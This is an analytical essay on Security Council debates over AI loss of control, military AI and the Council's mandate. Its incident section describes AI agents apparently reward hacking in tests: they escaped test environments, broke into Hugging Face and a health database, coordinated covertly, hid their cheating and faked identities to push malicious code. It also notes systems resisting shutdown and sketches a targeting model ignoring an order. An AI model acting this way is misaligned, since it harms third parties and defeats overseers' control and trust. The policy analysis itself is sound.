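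France treated loss of control as a separate subject in September 2026. The official theme was as general as the Korean one, but the Center on International Cooperation's account of the meeting lists the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a possible loss of human control, alongside the spread of dangerous expertise. Many observers saw loss of control as the main concern. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, opens by describing the whole meeting as a discussion of humans losing control of advanced AI.

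Barrot made the fullest French statement of the case in an article published five weeks after the meeting. He wrote that the summer's incidents showed that AI models can act outside the framework their designers had planned, and that they then become a very real threat. This definition uses only one of the three conditions, leaving out whether anyone could have stopped the models and how hard it was to recover. Its breadth helps a foreign minister who wants the Council to meet, because it rests on things that have already happened and doesn't depend on anyone believing in human extinction. But it is also broad enough to cover an agent that deletes a file.

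In the chamber, Barrot described the problem differently, saying that the development of AI's capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from Xinhua's Chinese service. Amodei similarly warned of a loss of control if capabilities accelerate beyond developers' ability to control them, Xinhua reported in English. On this view, the danger is a gap between what AI can do and what people can manage, which could widen for years without causing an incident. France's framing thus combined an account of recent accidents with a forecast, and the evidence for the accidents is much firmer.

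### What happened in 2026

Both sets of accidents that prompted France's meeting began while the developers were testing their models. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI and lasted from 9 to 13 July. Barrot writes that the agents were looking for the answers to the exercise they were supposed to solve. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which Stanciuc cites, records about 17,600 actions over five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel later described a swarm of agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Bengio told the Council that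 agents had also changed their answers to hide their cheating.

If Barrot is right about the answers, this looks like large-scale reward hacking. The agents were still working on the exercise, but they had found a way to do well at it that involved another company's property and that no sensible person would have approved. They need not have wanted to harm Hugging Face.

It is less clear what happened in Anthropic's cases, because Stanciuc and Barrot describe them differently. Stanciuc writes that the company reported four cases in which its Claude models reached third parties' real systems during similar tests. Barrot calls them a series of accidents but describes only one company's infrastructure. He writes that several versions of Claude entered it without authorisation and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities. He may have chosen the most serious case or combined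 several. Four separate intrusions would be more worrying than one involving several models, because they would suggest that the problem is more common.

Barrot adds that Claude was not supposed to have internet access. That could mean the model broke through a barrier or that the barrier was missing. If a developer sets a break-in exercise and forgets to seal the test environment, much of the blame lies with the developer, because the model may simply be doing the exercise on the wrong target. Breaking through a working barrier would be stronger evidence of a problem with the model. But the false identities are a reason not to treat the Anthropic cases as a mere configuration error, since few developers would want an agent to invent people to pass off malicious code, even in a simulation.

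Two further incidents support the same point, though Barrot did not include them in his stated reasons. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

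| Incident | Outside its limits? | Stopped in time? | Hard to recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes: they left the test environment and entered another company's systems | No: the activity went on for five days | No sign of lasting loss of control |
| Anthropic's Claude models, four cases | Yes: they reached real outside systems during tests | Uncertain: Barrot describes an attempt to release malicious code, not a success | No sign of lasting loss of control |
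| OpenAI agent at an Australian health database, June 2026 | Yes: it had no permission to be there | Uncertain: the government heard about it only in September | Direct effects minor, according to the prime minister |

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of loss of control on the plain definition, because nobody stopped the agents in time, meaning before they entered someone else's systems. It does not meet the stricter definition, because the activity ended and Hugging Face survived; its chief executive briefed the Council ten weeks later. The incident weakens one reason the experts gave for thinking the severe scenarios distant, which was that agents break down on long tasks, since the coordinated activity lasted five days. But many agents working in short bursts might still be less capable than one agent following a plan for five days, so the incident doesn't settle how far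 long-term planning has come.

Barrot and Bengio also described these events differently. Barrot called them "accidents", a term that directs attention to the companies' safety engineering. Bengio spoke of "coordinated cyberattacks", which describes how the events looked to the targets. Both descriptions are accurate. "Accident" better fits the absence of human intent, but it can make an agent's search for a way out sound like a mechanical failure.

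### Is the threat real?

Some critics accept that the incidents happened but reasonably regard the larger threat as speculative, since nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system and experts disagree widely about whether anyone will. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that there is not enough evidence to say whether, or how, the behaviour of today's models would develop into an irreversible loss of control.

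Bengio argued in 2025 that governments should plan for loss of control even if its probability is small, because the harm would be so large. On its own, this argument would justify a meeting about any terrible event that someone can imagine and assign a small probability. It needs some evidence that the probability is more than a guess, and in 2025 most of that evidence came from laboratory tests that researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour.

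The 2026 incidents supply some of what was missing. They affected targets outside the laboratory and involved several behaviours that worry researchers, such as getting round barriers and concealing conduct. The models came from two competing companies, so one firm's carelessness is a less convincing explanation. But each incident began in a test, which can put a model under pressures that an ordinary customer never would. The incidents are good evidence that agents can break out and do unauthorised things for days, but weak evidence about whether people could ever lose the ability to stop them.

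The UN's own scientists had taken a cautious position earlier that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) explains that the General Assembly gave the panel a strictly scientific, non-political mandate. Its 40 members are meant to record disagreements as well as consensus. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, they found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reported that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that violations are likely. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either, but engineers can use decades of crash data to estimate the risk. There is no comparable record for AI agents, and the panel warned that evidence was having trouble keeping pace with the technology, as the journalist Olivia Le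 Poidevin reported. Governments may have to choose between deciding before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late.

Another suspicion is that AI companies talk up the danger to sell their products. A warning that a model is too powerful to control may attract investors and customers by suggesting that the model is very capable. Such warnings can also lead to regulations that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. Much of the information about these incidents comes from the developers. Two of the people who warned the Council about advanced AI were running companies that build it.

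Bengio himself acknowledged in September 2026 that many people see the warnings as a marketing stunt, Stanciuc reports, but replied that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it. "The dangers are real and imminent," he told the ambassadors. He was hardly promoting the companies, since in the same speech he accused them of having no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their claim to be trapped in a race, saying the race was the product of their own choices.

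His reply is persuasive about the incidents. Hugging Face produced its own timeline of the break-in, and although it is also an AI company, it gains little from publicising a breach of its systems. The Australian government had even less reason to join a marketing campaign. The scientific panel's account is less independent than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the panel, but 39 other members share responsibility for its work. He also has a stake in the subject through LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. None of this gives much reason to doubt that the break-ins took place.

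The word "imminent" is harder to defend. It fits further break-ins like those in the summer better than it fits a catastrophe, because the International AI Safety Report had found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control.

But safety that depends on what models can't yet do is fragile, because the companies are working hard to make the models more capable. Lee's tiger cub would likewise be safe to handle only because it is small, while its keepers try to make it grow as fast as they can.

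There may also have been incidents the public hasn't heard about. Barrot wrote that it would be naive to think governments know about all of them, and Australia's three-month wait lends his view some support. The small number of known cases is therefore poor evidence of how large or small the problem is.

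## Control of weapons and control of AI models

At the September 2026 meeting, Sam Altman stressed the need to keep advanced AI under meaningful human control, Xinhua reported. He meant models like those his company builds. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for years about "meaningful human control" of weapons, which some states believe the laws of war require, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. A minister can easily support both demands without noticing that Altman's applies to software companies and the Geneva demand to armies.

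### Three meanings of control

Control of weapons means that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. Portugal's president, Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, told the Council in September 2025 that "human control, decision and accountability" should be central to the use of force, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. At the same meeting, Guterres said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A weapon's software can be quite basic, since a drone that only has to recognise tanks needs far less software than a chatbot.

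Control of a model means that its developer can keep it within its limits and stop it if it exceeds them. This control matters even if no army uses the model. Altman said in 2026 that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

State control means a government's authority over AI on its territory, including who may build it and under what rules. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, gave the clearest example in September 2026. According to 尚 and 谭, he said reducing AI's risks starts with ensuring human control over what AI does, but that each state should decide on those controls for itself. He also wanted any dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus.

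Lepkin used "control" in two senses in quick succession. His opening point sounds like Altman's, but the rest is about who writes the rules, and it leaves little room for international inspectors or for companies to take part in negotiations. A year earlier, the US representative had also used "control" to mean authority when rejecting efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI governance.

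These kinds of control can fail separately:

| Event | Control of weapons | Control of the model | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army's drone chooses and attacks a target by itself, as its designers intended | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not at issue, since nobody used armed force | Lost | Kept on paper, since national law still applied to the company |
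| People download a foreign model that their government has banned and use it for homework | Not at issue | Kept | Lost |

The drone in the table may already exist. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, said that in August 2026 a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, had made its own targeting decision and killed three Ukrainians. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), a report on the Council meeting, quotes him. The word "seemingly" matters because it is hard to tell from outside whether a pilot or a program picked the target.

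The same news story moves from Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI" to the question of whether humans or machines should make life-and-death decisions. Barrot encouraged this mixing of the two issues when he compared AI with HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL raises both issues because it disobeys its crew and kills most of them. The OpenAI agents disobeyed but killed nobody. If Toyama is right, the Russian drone may have done exactly what its makers wanted.

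### Military AI in the concept notes

Neither the British nor the Korean note contains the word "control". Both cover military AI, though, and Korea gave it more room.

Britain devoted three sentences to armed conflict in the note that Woodward sent to the Secretary-General. It predicted that widespread military adoption of AI would change the nature of armed conflict. It saw opportunities, including "peaceful resolutions before the point of conflict". It also said that AI could worsen existing risks, such as cyber capabilities, and might create new ones in combination with other technologies.

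A speaker could use this passage to raise almost any military use of AI. But Britain didn't mention autonomous weapons or ask who should decide to fire, although a group of government experts had been discussing both in Geneva since 2017. None of Britain's three guiding questions refers to armed forces either. A delegation that preferred to talk about peacekeeping could do so without appearing evasive.

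In the note that Cha circulated, Korea asked states to share their approaches to responsible AI, "including its application in the military domain". The note mentioned decision-support systems alongside weapon platforms. These systems are programs that sort intelligence and may suggest targets for a person to approve, so an army can use them heavily and still say that humans make every decision. Korea also promoted its own work, listing a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI and a General Assembly resolution it had co-sponsored.

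"Responsible" use implies that armies will use AI and should use it well, so a state that wants to ban a type of weapon has to raise the idea itself. Several speakers went beyond the note. Guterres again called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and Poland's president suggested that the Council take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Pakistan's defence minister warned that AI shortens the time leaders have to decide, leaving less room for diplomacy. He said that in his country's recent conflict with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time.

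The disadvantage of Korea's approach was that the debate ranged too widely. The Stimson Center found that states had raised autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the reliability of information, and that some had discussed other technologies. It concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus to do more on AI. Korea had suggested one possible limit in its note, writing that the Council could draw attention to risks that "might fall outside the scope" of other UN processes. Read strictly, this could be a reason to leave autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva.

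France chose a narrower subject, advanced models. This brings in the companies, which can explain what their models did and how they test them. It leaves out weapons that work without an advanced model, which probably include most of the drones now in use. The invited briefers were a scientist and three company heads, so none spoke from the point of view of a soldier or a weapons inspector. Kilani reported that Ambassador Bonnafont did raise military AI in the Council, but at a broader debate in November.

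### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

An autonomous weapon is usually described as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States mainly discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty with 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

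The experts have made some progress. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report growing support for a two-part approach, which would ban systems that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and restrict all others. In 2025 most states also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but states still disagree about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argue that existing law already implies such a requirement. The United States regards it as useful guidance on how to obey the law, so in its view an army would not break the law merely by removing the human from the decision.

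The General Assembly in New York doesn't need consensus, so it can move faster. It held two days of consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. In November its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a Korean and Dutch resolution on military AI in general, as Kayla Lee reported in *Diplomacy Journal*, and in December the Assembly adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons. But Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and in 2025 most states still considered Geneva the best place for work on autonomous weapons.

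Guterres had asked for a legally binding instrument by 2026. When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, two years after his deadline.

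Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed the text early in the week. The United States and Russia then weakened it step by step. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By half past three, both phrases had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

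Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and he based part of his account on conversations in the corridors. However, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The expert group's previous task, set in 2023, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". After three years of talks, states have moved from working on the elements of an instrument to working on an instrument, and there will be no treaty by the end of 2026.

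### A targeting system that ignores an order

Suppose an army builds an advanced model into a targeting system. The model analyzes drone footage, proposes targets and sends their coordinates to an artillery unit once an officer approves. It proposes a building, but the officer sees an ambulance outside and tells the system to hold. The model sends the coordinates anyway because it is still following an earlier order to destroy every rocket launcher in the area, and the unit fires.

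Control of the weapon has failed, because a person's decision had no effect. Control of the model has also failed, because the model broke a limit and nobody stopped it in time. Separating the two failures may seem pointless, since the distinction doesn't change who died.

The distinction is still useful because the two failures need different repairs. Military investigators would ask why the software could reach the guns without a person turning a key. The developer's engineers would ask why the model gave an old order more weight than a new one, and whether it might do the same in a bank or a hospital. Requiring a key for the guns wouldn't change how the model behaves in a hospital. Retraining the model might, but it wouldn't show the army whether the officer had enough time to look at each target.

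A small change to the story shows that the problems can occur separately. If the model obeys perfectly but proposes 300 targets an hour, the officer has twelve seconds for each and may simply approve them all. Human control has then become a formality, although the developer has no disobedience to fix. The officer can stop any strike but has no time to judge whether to, which is a good argument for the Geneva phrase, since it includes "judgment" as well as "control".

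The officer might instead order a strike on a school, and the model might refuse because its developer trained it to. It would have disobeyed its operator but stayed within its developer's limits. The officer would call this a loss of control, while the developer would say that the model worked. If the developer is foreign, the officer's government may object most strongly of all, since a company abroad has in effect overruled its army. Even if the refusal saved the children, Lepkin's insistence on national decisions looks less like an excuse in this case.

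The ambulance case would also be difficult for the UN's existing bodies to handle. Diplomats in Geneva might disagree about whether the system was an autonomous weapon, since its designers meant it to wait for approval. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin discuss the UN's scientific panel on AI as part of the work on civilian AI, so an army's targeting system may be outside the panel's usual work.

### Whether to keep the subjects apart

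Separating control of weapons from control of AI models is convenient for military powers. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons and large armed forces, and a meeting about models that escape from tests mostly embarrasses companies. The separation also leaves autonomous weapons to a forum where one state can block any decision. According to the Stimson Center, Russia argued in the 2025 debate that Council work on AI would duplicate that of bodies such as the Geneva expert group. Fourteen months later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva. Other states therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a government says that a subject belongs in another forum.

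The argument for addressing control of weapons and control of AI models separately is that each subject already has enough opponents. A government that would share warnings about escaped models might refuse if the same text also restricted its drones. The breadth of the 2025 debate gives this argument some support.

But the Geneva talks are poor evidence for separating control of weapons from control of AI models, because they stalled while dealing only with weapons. Discussing models separately hasn't produced agreement either. In September 2026, at a meeting mainly about advanced models, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios still rejected any "new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz report.

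A debate needs no agreed text, so states can discuss control of weapons and control of AI models together with little drawback beyond the extra time. Guterres combined the two subjects on 24 November. He called military AI without human control unacceptable, according to Anadolu's *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı*, and in the same debate asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems. In a negotiation, every extra subject gives some state another reason to refuse, so separate texts are probably wiser.

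If weapons and advanced models were covered by separate texts, however, armies would avoid the rules on advanced models if that text exempted military use. In September, Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. A government could support both proposals but add a line excluding military systems. States would then not have to report a military model that shelled an ambulance against an officer's orders, even though they would have to report a model that broke into a company's servers.

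## Is advanced AI a matter for the Security Council?

Every concept note on AI relies on a phrase from the UN Charter, "international peace and security". The phrase describes the Security Council's responsibility, but the Charter doesn't define it or list the subjects it covers, so each presidency has to argue or assume that it covers AI. Governments have disagreed about this since 2023, partly because the Council can discuss a subject, investigate a situation or find that a threat to the peace exists, and a subject that deserves discussion may fall far short of justifying such a finding.

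### What the Charter allows

Under Article 24(1) of the UN Charter, members give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for maintaining international peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf. The General Assembly can take up the same matters, because the Council's responsibility is primary rather than exclusive. The Charter doesn't limit the Council to particular weapons or methods. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) calls the Charter "technology-neutral" and cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapons a state uses.

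The Council can discuss a subject without making a finding or obliging anyone to act afterwards. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings specifically on technology between late 2016 and the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, reports that members also held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

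Article 34 goes further and lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to determine whether its continuation is likely to endanger peace. The threshold is low, since neither the use of force nor a breach of law is required. If Australia had blamed the US government, and not just OpenAI, for the agent that got into its health database in June 2026, the dispute could have qualified even though the direct effects were minor.

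In practice, members often discuss an incident without opening a formal investigation. Georgia wrote to the Council in February 2020 about a large cyberattack on its government offices, courts and media. Members discussed it in a closed meeting under "any other business". Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. The discussion produced no formal outcome.

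If the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, it can use its binding powers under Chapter VII. States are wary of asking for such a determination even when they are furious. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over a cyberattack on its government's systems, but its letter to the Council did not describe the attack as a use of force or an armed attack. The Council has made no Article 39 determination about AI, and NYU CIC lists what AI means for Article 39 among the underdeveloped questions.

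The Council's decisions under both articles are political rather than strictly legal, as Security Council Report points out. In effect, advanced AI becomes a threat to the peace when enough members vote to call it one and no permanent member vetoes the text. This is uncomfortably circular, but it also means that arguments about the Council's remit are mostly about whether involving the Council is wise.

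The argument for involving the Security Council has four premises: advanced AI can cause grave harm across borders, states acting alone cannot prevent that harm, it falls within the Council's mandate, and the Council adds something that other bodies do not. Britain and the Republic of Korea largely took these premises for granted in their concept notes, although each premise is open to a serious objection.

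### Grave harm across borders

Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on an enormous scale, according to the record of its *9381st meeting* (2023). Jack Clark of Anthropic added that AI systems were unpredictable as well as open to misuse, and compared building them to building engines without understanding combustion. The incidents of 2026 have since shown that such harm can cross borders. An American company's agent entered an Australian government database during a test in which no Australian took part.

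It is less clear that the harm is grave. The 2026 incidents embarrassed companies and governments and wasted their time and money, but did not cause mass casualties. The warnings of mass death are still predictions. Brazil's ambassador argued in 2023 that it was premature to view AI mainly as a security subject, because people had developed it mostly for civilian purposes and its largest effects would probably be peaceful. That still seems plausible. If AI transforms medicine and schooling, the Security Council will have little to contribute to either.

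But a technology can be mostly peaceful and still be dangerous enough to need attention, as nuclear physics is. Article 34 also covers future dangers, since its test is whether a situation is *likely* to endanger peace. Security Council Report gives a practical reason not to wait: the risks of a new technology may become clear only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. This is a good reason to hold meetings and investigate incidents, but it doesn't justify an Article 39 finding, which would require something much worse than the events of summer 2026.

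Russia has moved towards accepting that advanced AI is dangerous. In September 2025 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, warned the Council that a race to develop a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" might pose existential risks to humanity, as the arms race did (TASS, *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*). He blamed the rivalry more than the technology. Even so, the comparison to the nuclear arms race makes it hard to maintain that AI has little to do with peace and security.

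### States acting alone

Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced AI, Xinhua reported. Bonnafont said in November that no state or company could act alone, according to Kilani. Guterres had given some reasons in 2023, saying that powerful models were already available to the public, that people could move AI tools around the world almost without trace, and that private companies led the field to an extent rarely seen in other strategic technologies.

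This may be too generous to the governments that host those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and Congress could pass a law requiring them to seal their test environments. It wouldn't need the Security Council's approval. On this view, the summer's incidents were a failure of national regulation, and a Council meeting is a roundabout way of asking the US government to regulate its own companies.

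The objection holds for the United States but not for Australia, which can't write the rules for an American company's internal tests. Even the United States can't govern models that companies build in other countries. It may also hesitate to restrain its own companies if it expects China to press ahead, and China may reason the same way about the United States. Most states therefore depend on others for protection, but the governments they depend on most include permanent members of the Council, which can veto any resolution that would oblige them to help.

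### Russia's objection of 2023

Before and during the first meeting, Britain explained why it thought AI was within the Council's mandate. Its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, told PassBlue for *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* that Britain would use its presidency to focus on the greatest threats "of today and tomorrow". At the meeting, Cleverly said that AI would affect the Council's own work. His examples, summarised in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, included deterrence, disinformation and the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction.

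Polyanskiy, who spoke last, said that AI was at an early stage and that "the unknowns are still far more numerous than the knowns". He said the choice of the Council as the place to discuss it was therefore "not obvious to us". He found "no concrete arguments" in the British concept note for an organic connection between AI and international peace and security, only "a disparate set of technological trends" that one could apply to any field.

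Polyanskiy had also asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to international peace and security. It listed three dangers: cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He concluded that the general connection was "somewhat artificial" and that artificial intelligence agreed with him. But the answer he read out did not really support his conclusion, because it began by stating that AI could pose certain threats to international peace and security, though it could also do good.

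More substantially, he argued that experts should first work out what the risks are, how large they are and how to respond, which would probably take years. He said this work had already begun elsewhere, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and in a General Assembly working group on the security of information technology, and that duplicating it would do harm. He added that the main source of danger was AI's "unscrupulous champions" in the West, not AI itself. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

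Polyanskiy had a point about the note, which covers so many subjects that a reader could easily lose sight of why the Security Council should care. But he then spent several minutes on internet access and the price of smartphones in sub-Saharan Africa, important subjects that are further from the Council's usual work than most of what Britain had listed.

His argument about timing is a much stronger reason to delay making rules than to avoid discussion, since members who know little about a subject are the most likely to benefit from a briefing.

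The mandate question also has different answers for malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use fits easily within the Council's mandate because AI is simply a new way to carry out the kinds of attack the Council already deals with. If one state uses AI to attack another, the Council's role is obvious. If terrorists use it, the Council already has the counter-terrorism machinery it created in resolution 1373 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Global Issues mentions in connection with militants' use of AI.

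The case for Security Council involvement is harder to make for loss of control than for malicious use, because loss of control can happen without any government or armed group doing anything hostile. NYU CIC observes that the UN's founders designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. An AI agent that hacks into a company while looking for the answers to a test doesn't fit that design well.

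Such an accident could still plausibly lead to a conflict. During a military crisis, a company's agents might escape from a test and break into the power grid of a rival state. That state's investigators might trace the intrusion to servers in the company's home country but have no way of knowing whether a general ordered it or nobody did. The company may not know yet either. Security Council Report notes that even when investigators link a cyber operation to a particular device, they may not learn who directed it. The danger is in how a frightened government responds, which is what the Council is supposed to worry about. Article 34 covers "any situation" likely to cause friction and does not require a culprit.

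Loss of control can fall within the Security Council's mandate, but not every instance does. For example, if an agent deletes its user's files, that is a matter for the user and the developer.

### Which UN body should take the lead

States that accept all of this may still prefer another forum. In 2023, Brazil called the General Assembly the best place for a structured, long-term discussion because every UN member belongs to it, and warned that concentrating the debate in the Council would treat AI too much as a security issue. Ghana, also then a Council member, said that developing principles should not be left to the Council alone. Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor the threat but follow the Assembly on law.

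| Body | Who takes part | Work on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All UN member states | Resolutions on AI, including military AI | Its resolutions on AI do not bind states |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assessing the evidence | Non-military AI only; no power to act |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies and other groups | Discussing how to govern AI | Non-military AI only; a forum for talks |
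| Global Mechanism on the security of information technology | All UN member states | Cyber threats, including those that use AI | Works by consensus |
| Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons | Parties to the conventional weapons convention | Weapons that select and attack targets | Works by consensus |

States launched the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue through the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted at the UN in September 2024. The Global Mechanism succeeds the working group that Polyanskiy had mentioned.

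In September 2026 Russia again argued for these specialised forums. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin (transliterated from the Chinese in 尚 and 谭, and possibly "Lepkin"), said that AI-enabled cyberattacks belonged in the Global Mechanism and military AI in the Geneva group. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports his speech. He pointed out that the Geneva experts had adopted a consensus report earlier that month that included a working definition of autonomous weapons and ways of ensuring human control. He also complained that Western states predominate in the Council, that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats, and that the West might use the Council to entrench its lead in AI.

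The complaint about seats is fair. No African or Latin American country has a permanent one, and an AI rule that fifteen states wrote for all the others would start with little support. The complaint is less persuasive coming from Russia, which, unlike the developing countries Repkin spoke for, can veto any resolution the West proposes.

Repkin's list of forums covers cyberattacks and weapons, but RAPSI reports no suggestion from him about where governments should raise an incident in which an AI model escapes from its developer. The scientific panel could study the incident and the Global Dialogue could discuss it, but neither has the Security Council's authority to investigate under Article 34, and neither could order anyone to do anything. If the model belonged to an army, even studying or discussing the incident would be outside their remit.

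The best argument for involving the Council is that it can act in an emergency. It can meet at short notice, bring together the governments concerned and, in principle, bind all of them. Brazil's ambassador, despite his doubts, said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI. The Council would deal with particular crises, leaving the General Assembly to write general rules.

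The General Assembly and the Security Council divided work on small arms in a similar way. According to Security Council Report, an Assembly-led process produced a programme of action in 2001 on the illegal trade in these weapons, while the Council dealt with them through arms embargoes and peacekeeping missions in particular countries. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and didn't adopt a general resolution on them until 2013, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development, where companies release new models every few months.

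The Council's speed is also largely theoretical, because a quick meeting doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The Stimson Center writes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams and now has to use them on problems that arise "at the speed of algorithms". Security Council Report wrote in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) that it expected no outcome from the British meeting.

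NYU CIC sees more value in Council discussions. It argues that when states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere, they help to build customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must. This is possible, but custom also depends on what states do, so a government contributes little if it endorses human control at the UN while removing it from its own drones.

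For now, the Council mainly brings attention to AI. Foreign ministers come to its meetings, and in September 2026 the heads of three AI companies answered its invitation. This attention has some value, but less than supporters of a Council role promise.

### Three precedents

The Council has faced this kind of argument before, over disease and climate change.

In January 2000, US Vice-President Al Gore chaired a Security Council meeting on AIDS in Africa, the first time the Council had treated a disease as a security problem. In July, the Council unanimously warned in resolution 1308 that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", but it did not find a threat to the peace. Most of its requests concerned peacekeepers, who could catch or spread the virus on a mission. It asked for better training for them and encouraged states to offer their troops voluntary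 testing and counselling. It also acknowledged the General Assembly's important role in fighting the disease.

The Council went further on Ebola. In September 2014, after the virus had killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa, the Council determined in resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. This is the language of Article 39, but the Council imposed no sanctions. It called on states to send help and to lift general travel and border restrictions, and the next day the General Assembly backed a UN emergency health mission. In 2020 the Council was more cautious about COVID-19. It described the pandemic in resolution 2532 as "likely to endanger" peace, which is closer to the wording of Article 34.

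Efforts to have the Council treat climate change as a general security issue have failed. Britain brought the subject to the Council in 2007, and members later recognised its effects in particular places, such as the Lake Chad region. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a general resolution that would have made climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. More than 110 states co-sponsored it and twelve of the fifteen Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained. Russia said the text would turn a scientific and economic issue into a political one, and India argued that the subject belonged in the UN climate talks, where every state has a say.

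Malicious use best fits the HIV/AIDS precedent. The Council dealt with only the part of the pandemic that affected its own missions and left the rest to others. It could do the same with AI-generated disinformation aimed at peacekeepers, which Britain described in its 2023 note, or with terrorists' use of AI. Its members would not have to agree that AI as a whole is a threat to the peace.

A severe loss of control would resemble an Ebola outbreak. Nobody intends the harm, it spreads across borders, and early warning from the country where it started may protect others. The Council could find that the event was a threat without accusing any government, as it did with Ebola in 2014. But Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted help and had no veto, whereas the home state of an escaped model might well be a permanent member that would rather handle the matter quietly.

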